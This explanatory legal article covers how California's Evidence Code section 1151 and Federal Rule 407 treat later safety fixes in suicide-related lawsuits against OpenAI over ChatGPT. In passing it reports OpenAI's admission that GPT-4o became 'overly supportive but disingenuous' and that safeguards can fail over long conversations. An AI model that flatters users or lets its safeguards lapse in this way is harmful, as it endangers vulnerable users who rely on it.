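A company that improves its chatbot after a death may worry that a jury will treat the improvement as an admission of fault. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from using a precaution taken after an event to prove negligence or other culpable conduct, if taking it earlier would have made the event less likely. The rule is meant to avoid punishing people for making things safer.

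California does not extend the protection to strict liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured when his vehicle went off a road blamed its aluminium gearbox. The manufacturer later switched to a stronger metal. The state's supreme court let the jury hear about the change because strict liability does not depend on culpable conduct. It also doubted that a mass producer would risk more lawsuits and bad publicity by leaving a dangerous product unrepaired just to keep evidence of the repair from a jury.

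The Raines' lawyers could therefore use the parental controls of September 2025 to support their claim that ChatGPT's design was defective, but not to prove that OpenAI was careless. Jurors hearing both claims would have to consider the evidence for one and ignore it for the other, which is hard to do. The controls also show only that the feature was feasible in September, so the Raines would still have to persuade the jury that it was feasible before Adam's death in April.

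Federal courts are stricter about evidence of later fixes. Since 1997, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has barred plaintiffs from using them to prove a product defect or the need for a warning, as well as negligence. Plaintiffs can still use them for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was possible if the company denies it. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, which sued OpenAI in federal court, will probably find it harder than the families in the San Francisco proceeding to use the same improvements.

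How the rule applies also depends on when each person was hurt. The improvements of autumn 2025 came after Adam Raine's death but before Bowen Wan's in February 2026. In her parents' case, those improvements are part of the product's history, and her parents can ask why OpenAI took such care over suicide but not over prescription drugs.

Section 1151 covers precautions, not a company's explanation of what went wrong. The Raines' lawyers quickly used the admission about long conversations that OpenAI made in its post of 26 August 2025. Tech Justice Law similarly quotes OpenAI as admitting that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". That quotation is weaker evidence than it appears, because OpenAI was describing an update from late April 2025, and Michael Lines had attempted suicide on 28 March, before the update.

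A cautious lawyer would tell a company to fix the fault and say as little as possible about it. Google announced the Gemini changes without describing any failure. If other companies follow that advice, users will still get the safeguards, but rival developers will have to discover for themselves, possibly after another death, that a safeguard can fail after several hundred messages.
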